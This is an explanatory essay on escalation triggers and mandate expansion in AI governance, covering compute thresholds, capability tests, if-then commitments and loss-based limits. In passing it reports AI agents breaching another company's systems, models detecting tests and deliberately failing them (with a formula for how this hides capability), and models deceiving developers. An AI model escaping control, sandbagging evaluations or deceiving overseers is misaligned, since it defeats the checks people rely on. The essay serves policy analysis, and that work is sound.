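# Escalation triggers in AI governance and the expansion of governance mandates

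## What are escalation triggers and mandate expansion?

An escalation trigger is a condition, written in advance, that sets off a stronger governance measure. For example, a law might require an AI company to admit an outside auditor once a test shows that its newest model has certain dangerous skills. The mandate of a body that applies such rules is the tasks and powers it has formally received and the purposes for which it may use them. Mandate expansion is the widening of any of these. Risk managers have written most about triggers, and political scientists about mandates. In AI governance, the same clause of a law often covers both, because the condition that lets an official act also defines the extent of that official's power.

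### The models and the worry

Most of these rules concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" loosely for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. Regulators need a more measurable criterion, and they have mainly used training compute and capability evaluations. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a model. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something specific, often something dangerous.

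Misuse is one of two kinds of catastrophe that governments and companies worry about. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks.

The other is loss of control, which *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts. In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such scenarios. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached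 the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it holds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can stop the next one.

### A three-step rule

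Suppose a legislature sets up an AI Safety Office with a single task, to reduce the risk that AI models help people make biological weapons. The office may demand reports, order outside audits and halt a model. Its mandate is to use these powers only to prevent mass death from such weapons. The legislature also specifies when each power becomes available.

| Step | Trigger | What the developer must do | When the duty ends |
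|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Training compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP | Send the office the model's evaluation results within 30 days | The developer withdraws the model |
| Outside audit | Novices with the model's help complete a harmless laboratory stand-in for weapon-making at least twice as often as novices with only a search engine | Let an independent auditor attack the model's safeguards | Two repeat tests in a row give a ratio below two |
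| Halt | The auditor gets past the safeguards in more than 1 of 100 attempts | Suspend release and further training | Two different auditors in a row stay at or below 1 in 100 |

The second column lists the triggers. A threshold is the value at which a trigger's condition is met, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, a ratio of two, or one success in a hundred. Some triggers, such as "the model has got out of its test environment", have no number. The ladder as a whole is a staged response, an ordered series of measures, each stricter than the last and each with its own trigger. The last column lists the de-escalation rules, which are the conditions under which a measure relaxes or ends. Without them, a halt imposed during a brief alarm would last until an official was willing to take the blame for lifting it.

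The example uses training compute only for the lightest step, and most specialists would probably approve. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024. Participants generally wanted different kinds of threshold for different decisions: whether a system needs closer scrutiny, whether it needs more safeguards, and whether development should pause. They disagreed about how much weight to give training compute, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. The questionnaire did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues concede that it may have implied that they are. The answers are therefore better evidence on how to design thresholds than on whether to have them.

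Companies can also bind themselves to a ladder of this kind. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky calls such promises if-then commitments, which require specific safeguards to be in place if a model has a specific capability.

A trigger also depends on definitions and data that the table does not show. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a framework that sorts AI incidents into three outcomes: "escalate", when countries need to coordinate, "alert", when sharing information or offering support is enough, and "discard". Some of its triggers call for escalation before anyone has confirmed any harm, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a developer's loss of control over it. They ran ten incidents through the framework, and five came out as escalate, two as alert and three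 as discard. When the sorting went badly, it was often because nobody had defined the harm in a way that could be scored, or because nobody had the data. The audit step in the example has the same weakness, since it requires an agreed meaning for "novice" and for "complete", and someone to run the test and pass on the result.

### Escalation, amendment and drift

Each row of the table has the form "if a quantity *q* reaches a threshold *t*, then a measure *m* applies, for a purpose *p*." This form helps to separate three kinds of change that look alike from outside, because in each one the office ends up doing more than before.

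Escalation changes only *q*. For example, a developer's previous model gave novices a ratio of 1.4 on the laboratory exercise, and its new model gives 2.3, which triggers an audit. Legislators chose this step when they passed the law, and the mandate's wording has not changed, though the developer may well complain of a power grab because the office has never used this power before.

In amendment, the legislature openly decides to change *t*, *m* or *p*. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, it might add loss of control to the office's task and write a new trigger for models that escape their test environments. This is mandate expansion through a bill, a debate and a vote, so citizens who dislike the result know whom to hold responsible.

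Mandate drift is the expansion of a mandate without a formal decision by those who granted it. Suppose ministers grow anxious about schools, and the office starts using its ordinary report forms to ask how models answer pupils' questions. Developers fill in the extra page because they don't want to quarrel with an office that can halt a model. Three years later, the office has a schools unit with a budget and a head. The purpose *p* has widened from biological weapons to include education, without any legislator having voted on the change.

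Political scientists already use "drift" to mean something close to the opposite of mandate drift as defined above. In *Drift and conversion*, Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) use it for cases where people deliberately hold a rule in place while its surroundings shift and alter its effects. The US minimum wage, for example, loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. Mandate drift is closer to what they call "conversion", the redirection of a rule to purposes beyond its original intent, as when corporations persuaded federal courts to apply the Sherman Act of 1890, a law against business trusts, to labour unions.

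Mandate expansion closely resembles "function creep", the usual complaint about databases that end up serving unannounced purposes, and "mission creep", a phrase journalists first used in 1993 about the military operation in Somalia. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that is imperceptibly transformative and for that reason contestable. Koops also examines how people use the term, which is pejorative. They use it to claim that a series of small steps has added up to a change in kind, and to demand the debate that those steps avoided.

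Similarly, "drift" means that a mandate expanded without anyone deciding to expand it, and the result may be good or bad. If the office, whose mandate covers only biology, starts to collect reports of AI-assisted break-ins at hospitals and its warnings stop an attack, the drift has had a good result. If the legislature instead votes, after a full debate, to let the office license tutoring software, mainly because existing schools fear the competition, the expansion is entirely open but quite possibly harmful. Sometimes the case for expansion is strong. *Guardrails for growth* (British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, including missing risk thresholds and missing powers to restrict or halt deployment. Filling those gaps would mean openly giving public bodies much more power by statute.

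### A hard case

The three kinds of change are harder to tell apart when the law lets an official move a threshold. Suppose the legislators expected the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to go out of date and gave the office's director the power to adjust it. In her third year, she lowers it to 10²⁴, a hundredth of the old value. A company that trained a tutoring model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP must now report, even though it has changed nothing since.

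This is not escalation, because *t* changed and *q* did not. It resembles an amendment in that there is a formal decision with a date and a signature, but the legislature only authorized the director to make that decision.

Her defenders will answer that this is enough of a decision. Legislatures delegate technical adjustments all the time, and if every use of a delegated power counted as drift, the word would cover most of what regulators do. Her defenders can also argue that the threshold has to change to keep working. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues warned that compute thresholds can quickly become ineffective, and compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. If developers learn to produce the same dangerous skill with a hundredth of the computation, a threshold that stays at 10²⁶ will miss the models the legislators had in mind. That would be drift in the sense used by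 Hacker and colleagues, where a law loses its effect while its text stays the same. On this view, the director preserves her mandate by lowering the threshold.

Early drafts of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have created an agency called the Frontier Model Division. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, examines one draft that would have let the agency widen its own coverage. A model trained from scratch came under the agency only if it cost at least $100 million. The draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further. Their coverage depended on the compute used for fine-tuning, and the agency could change that threshold "at will". Ball saw no reason why it couldn't set separate thresholds for separate industries, or one so low that it covered virtually any model relevant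 to education or legal services. Legislators dropped the division before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed, so there is no evidence of how officials would have used this power.

Much of the disagreement is about purpose. If the director lowers the threshold because smaller models have begun to help novices with pathogens, more companies have to report, but the mandate is unchanged because the task, powers and purpose are still those the legislature chose. If she lowers it to gain some control over tutoring software, she is using a lawful power for a purpose nobody authorized, which is mandate drift even though the order is procedurally valid. The order would be the same in both cases, and she could cite the pathogen risk in either. Outsiders seldom have good evidence of motive, and officials often have several motives at once.

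Some people judge a mandate by the number of people under it, not by its purpose. They would say that a hundredfold cut creates a new mandate whatever the director intended, and that the legislature should have voted on it. This objection is harder to press when the cut comes in small steps, because there is no obvious year in which to call for the vote. Ten yearly cuts of about 37 per cent would reduce 10²⁶ to roughly 10²⁴, and none of them would make the news. This is the pattern Koops has in mind.

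### Why the two subjects meet

People favour fixed triggers for two largely unrelated reasons, speed and restraint. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, argue that agreeing on red lines and preparing measures before an AI crisis would let states respond quickly. Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, recommends if-then commitments partly because they don't restrict models that lack the dangerous capability. Similarly, an office that can halt a model only after an auditor has beaten the model's safeguards has much less power than one that can halt any model it considers dangerous.

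That restraint lasts only while the trigger's terms stay the same, and the threshold is just one of them. The office in the example could keep the ratio of two but redefine "novice" to include biology graduates, or shorten the laboratory exercise, and either change could raise or lower the number of models it audits. Whoever controls the trigger therefore has much of the control over the mandate, and there is no agreement on who that should be. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to make the final decisions about acceptable risk, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers.

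Having no regulator now might not prevent a broad one later. A reader who shared Ball's fears argued that if politicians had no existing agency to turn to, they would respond to the first AI scandal by passing a worse and broader law, so a minimal law now might prevent a larger one later. Both arguments are plausible, but neither Ball nor the reader gave evidence for them.

The design problem remains even if the director is honest. If the legislature takes away her power to move the reporting threshold, it protects the tutoring company from her successors, but it must then find time for a new vote when a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP turns out to help novices make a pathogen.

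## Why fix triggers before the danger appears?

The legislature could also write no triggers and instead give the AI Safety Office a general power to act against dangerous models, letting its officials judge each case. People who prefer to decide in advance argue that evidence of danger may come late, that safeguards take a long time to build, that those who have to act will have reasons not to once the evidence arrives, and that companies can prepare for a rule only if they know it.

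### Late evidence, slow safeguards

Karnofsky's *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) warned policymakers that many potential risks of AI have not emerged yet but could emerge quickly. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) gives the example of the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year.

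Even careful testing may not settle whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices build weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Karnofsky (2026), who by then worked at Anthropic, reports that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, even after a well-resourced randomized trial. A government that waits for proof may use up all the time it had to prepare.

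Preparation is slow partly because many people have to take part. To defend its models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, Anthropic needed people besides its researchers. Engineers had to fit filters into the production systems and keep their running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners offering the models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Governments are no faster, and Winter and Bullock expect that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers will take years.

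### Rules against discretion

By the time a model is dangerous, its developer has a lot to lose from admitting it. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, finding that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company came to think this gave it an incentive not to make that finding. This complicates the case for early triggers, because Anthropic had fixed its triggers in advance and the temptation shifted to how it measured whether a model had reached them.

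An older argument from economics doesn't depend on bad motives. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that officials who always choose the best action for the current situation can produce a worse result than officials bound by a rule. Suppose society would prefer to have no houses in a flood plain, but once people live there, the best policy is to build dams to protect them. People expect the dams, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Officials made the best choice at each point, but the result was the outcome society wanted to avoid. A law against building there would have prevented it.

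The proof needs only two periods. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be people's decisions in each period, *π*₁ and *π*₂ the government's policies, and *S* the benefit to society, which depends on all four. People look ahead, so *x*₁ depends partly on the *π*₂ they expect. An official who chooses *π*₂ when the second period arrives treats *x*₁ as settled. Someone who plans both periods at the start has to count one more term:

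(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) × (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)

The left-hand factor is how much people change their early decision when they expect a different later policy. The right-hand factor is how much that change is worth to society, both directly and through its effect on later decisions. Unless one of the two is zero, an official who decides at the time does worse than one who follows the best plan. Kydland and Prescott shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, and the prize committee called this a time consistency problem.

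A hypothetical AI case has the same structure. A developer can build safeguards before release for $50 million. If it doesn't, and hospitals and banks come to depend on the model, halting it would cost the public $400 million, while leaving it running until the developer adds the safeguards would cause an expected $300 million of harm. An official who decides at that point rightly lets the model run, because halting it would cost more than the expected harm. The developer foresees this and doesn't build the safeguards before release. If a law had already made the halt certain, the developer would have built them to keep its product on the market, and the public would have avoided both the harm and the cost of a halt.

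This works only if the developer believes the government will keep to the law. Kydland and Prescott therefore wanted simple rules, so that anyone can see when an official departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules should take effect only after two years. That delay would be hard to copy for AI. If a model's capability doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold in two years, so legislators would have to rely heavily on the emergency exception, and someone would have to define an emergency.

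A rule can still allow for changing circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts a flat ban on flood relief with a plan that prescribes different responses to different conditions, and an escalation trigger is the second type of rule. But Kydland and Prescott assumed that economists could use theory to compare rules and pick one that works well. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI safeguards, so their argument is a good reason to commit to some rule but gives little help in choosing one.

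### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment is the first full statement of this approach for AI, though he took the term "if-then commitments" from an earlier paper, and a few companies had published similar policies since late 2023. His main example combines a "tripwire" capability with safeguards and a promise to hold the model back until those safeguards are ready.

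The tripwire is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, with a substantial chance of success. Karnofsky suggests that this person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent. If a model can do this, its developer may deploy it only if even determined users would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the weights so that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

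Developers cannot test a model by having novices make and release actual weapons, so most tests give the model an easier task. A model that passes may still be some way from the tripwire. Karnofsky uses this gap as a buffer, so that safeguards are due when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

Karnofsky presents the commitment as a compromise between people who disagree about the future. People who think the capability will arrive soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect to pay for little beyond testing. The commitment also helps companies plan, since a developer that expects the capability in a certain year can work out how many security engineers it needs by then. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had greatly increased hiring for this reason. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for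 AI* (2024) extended the idea to six possible capabilities.

He did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. In his timeline, companies would experiment first, industry standards and outside audits would follow, and governments would then turn the practices that had worked into regulation. Until then, a company could include an escape clause in its commitments, releasing it from them if a competitor without similar commitments came close to building a more capable model. The clause protects careful developers from falling behind, but it also makes the commitments weakest in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

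### How early is early enough?

The size of the buffer depends on how long the safeguards take and how fast models improve. Let danger begin at capability level *D*, let a safeguard take *L* months to build, and let capability double every *d* months. Capability then doubles *L*/*d* times while the work goes on. For the safeguard to be ready in time, work has to start when capability reaches

*T* = *D* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

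| Capability doubles every | Trigger if the safeguard takes 12 months | Trigger if it takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | *D*/2 | *D*/4 |
| 6 months | *D*/4 | *D*/16 |
| 3 months | *D*/16 | *D*/256 |

If models start to improve twice as fast, the divisor is squared. Suppose an office expects a doubling time of six months and a safeguard that takes twelve, so it puts the trigger at a quarter of *D*. If the doubling time falls to three months just as work begins, the model reaches *D* when the safeguard is only half built. People are then exposed for six months, and the model has reached 4*D* by the time the safeguard is finished. If the doubling time instead rises to twelve months, the safeguard is ready a year too early, which wastes money.

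Growth may also speed up while the work is under way. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes three, capability doubles three times in a year and the trigger should be set at an eighth of *D*. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, starting from six months, capability would grow without limit within the year and no trigger would be early enough. No real system could sustain that, but Winter and Bullock take the possibility of some acceleration seriously because engineers at some leading companies report that AI already writes most of the code for the next generation of models.

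All of this assumes that someone can measure capability on a scale where doubling is meaningful, which is often doubtful, and knows where *D* lies. It also assumes that a test detects the crossing of the trigger as it happens. If the developer tests only every six months, the model may have crossed the trigger up to six months before a test detects it. The effective lead time in the example is then eighteen months, and the trigger drops from a quarter of *D* to an eighth.

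A pause, by contrast, shortens the lead time. If every developer near the trigger stops improving its models for *P* months, the lead time falls to *L* − *P*, and if they all stop until the safeguard is ready, the trigger can be at *D* itself. Developers that refuse to pause therefore need much earlier triggers. If a safeguard takes four years to build and the danger is two years away, their trigger should have gone off two years ago. In early 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers in that time without either pausing, potentially for years, or doing security work that would slow the company about as much.

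But an early trigger is hard to defend politically. Models that set it off at a sixteenth of *D* will look harmless to almost everyone, and their developers will object to paying for protection against something the models can't do.

### Waiting for a crisis

Governments may act only after a disaster, however strong the case for acting earlier. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper on preparing for an AI crisis, describes binding international coordination on many aspects of AI as close to impossible at present and suggests that a crisis might make it possible. But it also argues that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones.

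Wilkinson and colleagues rely mainly on three cases. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed when the financial crisis of 2007–08 began, and they gained power. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain's recently created National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response, and the country reformed how it handles such attacks. International rules hardly changed, because no international body had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. COVID-19 was far deadlier, yet it produced little lasting international machinery. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this partly to the weakness of the World Health Organization, which could not enforce anything.

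Three cases, chosen for their variety, cannot establish a general rule, and the explanation fits them a little too easily. The World Health Organization was also an existing institution, so existence alone isn't enough. Still, the cases suggest that a body without jurisdiction or powers is poor preparation for a crisis.

Chatham House therefore recommends drafting agreements before governments are ready to sign them. Its model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons. The United States led the drafting years before enough governments agreed to it. Chatham House also recommends that governments prepare domestic contingency powers that take effect automatically when specified triggers are met. Officials could then demand data quickly and temporarily restrict an AI system's operation, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency.

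Winter and Bullock also want governments to prepare, but with fewer commitments. They assume that AI might within ten years change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what benefits and risks it will bring. They also assume that governments will have to oversee AI because of its military uses, and that building the capacity to do so takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on information-gathering, whistleblower protection, testing, security and expert staff. This would be a small burden on companies. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, for example, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months.

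They include if-then rules among their flexible tools, but they warn against writing fixed definitions into statutes, such as the $100 million threshold in California's SB 1047. Months after legislators passed that bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model and had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the governor had signed the bill, its main threshold would already have been out of date.

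Winter and Bullock accept that evidence comes late and preparation is slow, but they would have governments choose most responses later. This avoids committing to a bad rule, but it leaves the problem Kydland and Prescott identified. Companies can't plan for a response that nobody has chosen, and officials will face the usual pressures when they choose it.

The two proposals also differ on emergency powers. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers, citing the US government's dispute with Anthropic. In their view, officials used powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries against a domestic company over a contract. Winter and Bullock admit that even their milder measures might encourage officials to regulate too much, and they rely on elected politicians to prevent it.

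### Objections

Triggers can't be written for dangers that nobody has thought of. Karnofsky conceded this in 2024, and he also thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. But he argued that many threats call for the same safeguards, so strong security for model weights would probably also help against dangers not yet identified. By 2026, he worried that Anthropic's focus on weight security, which he still considered extremely important, had drawn effort away from routine security work that protects against many kinds of attack. Triggers direct money and staff towards the listed dangers, which may weaken other protections.

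A trigger can also become an excuse, because a developer whose model scores just below the threshold can tell critics that it has met every obligation. Some campaigners complain that conditional promises took up years of talent and political effort that could have gone into slowing AI development directly. Defenders answer that governments were reluctant to impose direct limits, and that a rule wins more support if nobody has to give up what they are already doing.

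Some evidence suggests that a trigger leads people to prepare before it is met. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without its policy, though he is an insider judging a policy he helped develop. He also reports that staff lost their urgency when they turned to the next level, whose requirements were daunting and abstract. A trigger probably motivates people only if they think they can be ready for it.

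Other critics argue that an if-then commitment written in 2020 might well have required developers to pause if an AI system seemed to deceive people or feign agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The critics want companies to act as if they had made that commitment, and to pause until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

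Warning signs are easy to pick in hindsight, once they have appeared, and nobody knows what a company would have agreed to in 2020. A behaviour that sounded alarming in the abstract may also do little harm in a model too weak to act on it. Critics reply that a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

The example is a weak argument against fixing triggers early, since no AI company had published any in 2020. People may have got used to these warning signs partly because nobody had written down what should happen when they appeared. The example is a better argument against letting companies set triggers they can later revise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause.

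## What can serve as a trigger, and what does each kind miss?

Nobody can measure danger directly, so most triggers rely on a proxy, such as the size of a training run or a test score. A good proxy tracks the danger closely, reaches its threshold early, and can be observed by outsiders. It is also hard for a developer to keep below the threshold while building the same model. No known measurement meets all of these criteria.

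| Trigger | Link to the danger | When it fires | Who can observe it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loose, and looser as methods improve | Before or during training | The developer and the owner of the chips | Use methods that need less compute |
| Developer's spending | Very loose | Often years before a dangerous model exists | The developer and its accountants | Split the company or move costs to a partner |
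| Capability evaluation | Close, if the model shows its full ability | Once there is a model to test | The developer and any testers it admits | Test with little effort, or repeat the test until the model passes |
| Perplexity | Moderate; misses gains from later training | During the first stage of training | The developer | Train in a way that makes the score look worse |
| Incident | Direct | After something has gone wrong | The developer sees the event, and others see the harm | Look away, or keep quiet |

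### Training compute and spending

Developers can estimate training compute before they start. For a language model, a common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, it trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the AI Safety Office example. The developer knows both numbers long before anyone can test the model. The owner of the chips can make a rough check from how many the developer used and for how long.

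Compute is only weakly linked to danger because the same amount can produce very different levels of capability. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large quantities of text. In post-training, developers refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers on tasks such as writing code. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that these techniques turn compute into capability at different rates. Reasoning training, a kind of post-training, also lets a model perform better by using more computation when someone runs it, and that computation doesn't count as training.

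Better algorithms further weaken the link between compute and skill. If the compute needed for a given skill falls by two thirds every year, developers need only 1/81 as much after four years.

Something like this may already have happened to the 10²⁶ line. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements built on monitoring compute. A commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the largest may still exceed the line. The office would probably catch any that do and miss several others near the frontier.

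Lowering the threshold draws the opposite complaint. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP. He said leading models were at roughly a hundred times that figure and argued that the rule would burden smaller developers and so help their richer competitors. Sacks and the people worried about Anthropic's disclosure could both be right. If some frontier models need ten or more times as much compute as others, any threshold low enough to catch the efficient ones will also catch many weak models that used compute inefficiently.

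A legislature could base the trigger on the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes attaching duties to the few large companies that develop the most powerful models. Such a rule might cover any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would keep working if developers switched from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because they pay for researchers and chips either way. It would also cover conduct that isn't tied to any one model, such as how a company guards its weights or uses unreleased models internally.

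Yearly spending is harder to keep low than the cost of one training run. DeepSeek, for example, had to pay for staff, chips and failed experiments as well as its cheap final run. But spending shows almost nothing about whether a particular model is dangerous, and a small group that modifies or steals a powerful model may spend very little. Spending is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which companies must file reports, but a poor one for halting a release. California now has to decide which companies to cover under its frontier AI law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, counts this among the early decisions that will shape the state's risk management for years.

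### Capability evaluations

Evaluations come much closer to measuring the danger. If a model helps twice as many novices finish the laboratory exercise, it doesn't matter how its developer trained it or what the training cost. But testers need a model to test, so the trigger fires later, when the developer may already be using the model inside the company.

A test also measures only the ability that testers manage to draw out. The score depends on the prompts, tools and reasoning time they give the model. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can put little effort into testing, and an official who sees only the final score may not notice.

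Chance affects the result too. Suppose an auditor's true rate of success against a model's safeguards is 2 in 100, twice the limit above which the office orders a halt. In a test of 100 attempts, the model has about a 40 per cent chance of passing, because the auditor may succeed only once or not at all. With 1,000 attempts, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. If the developer can order three tests of 100 attempts and submit only the best, the chance of passing rises to nearly 80 per cent. The rule therefore needs to fix the number of attempts and require the developer to submit every result.

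The model itself can distort a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *s* when it tries, but recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and deliberately fails those. Testers then observe a success rate of

*s* × (1 − *r*)

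A model that could coach a weapon-maker successfully 40 per cent of the time, but recognised 80 per cent of tests and deliberately failed those, would score 8 per cent. That is below the 10 per cent Karnofsky suggested for his tripwire.

A model can detect that it is being tested and still perform at its full ability, which leaves its capability score valid. Detection is a bigger problem for tests of conduct, such as whether a model would deceive its operators, because good behaviour during a test the model has detected is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

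Tests also become less useful once most models get nearly full marks, because the scores stop showing progress. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, have become obsolete, while pretraining loss has held up remarkably well as a measure.

### Perplexity and the pace of progress

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. Suppose a model reads a passage and, at three successive points, gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss *L* is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

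*L* = −(ln 1/2 + ln 1/4 + ln 1/8) / 3 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Perplexity is e^*L*, which here is 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Developers treat perplexity as a rough sign of general ability because good prediction requires knowledge. For example, reliably predicting the last line of a proof requires knowing some mathematics.

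In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and proposed using them to set limits. As Kaplan (2026) describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

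The company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

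*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports an argument for applying the limits even to well-behaved systems. The argument is that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that its aims match those of the people it serves.

This is an if-then commitment with a series of thresholds that would control the pace of progress by making each step wait for better monitoring. But Constantin notes that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

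Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he finds three faults with it as the basis for a limit, one of which is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives the numbers Kaplan relies on, which pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of ability.

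| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. If he is right, a low loss is a good reason to tighten the rules for a model, but the rules shouldn't be relaxed just because its loss is high.

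His second objection is that developers could cheat while giving up almost nothing. As 凤凰网 explains, they could change their training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Under a limit like this, a developer gains by appearing weak, whereas people usually worry that it will inflate its score.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that if rules restrict only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that a model will behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that Anthropic also worries companies could use the time below the limit to find better ways of training.

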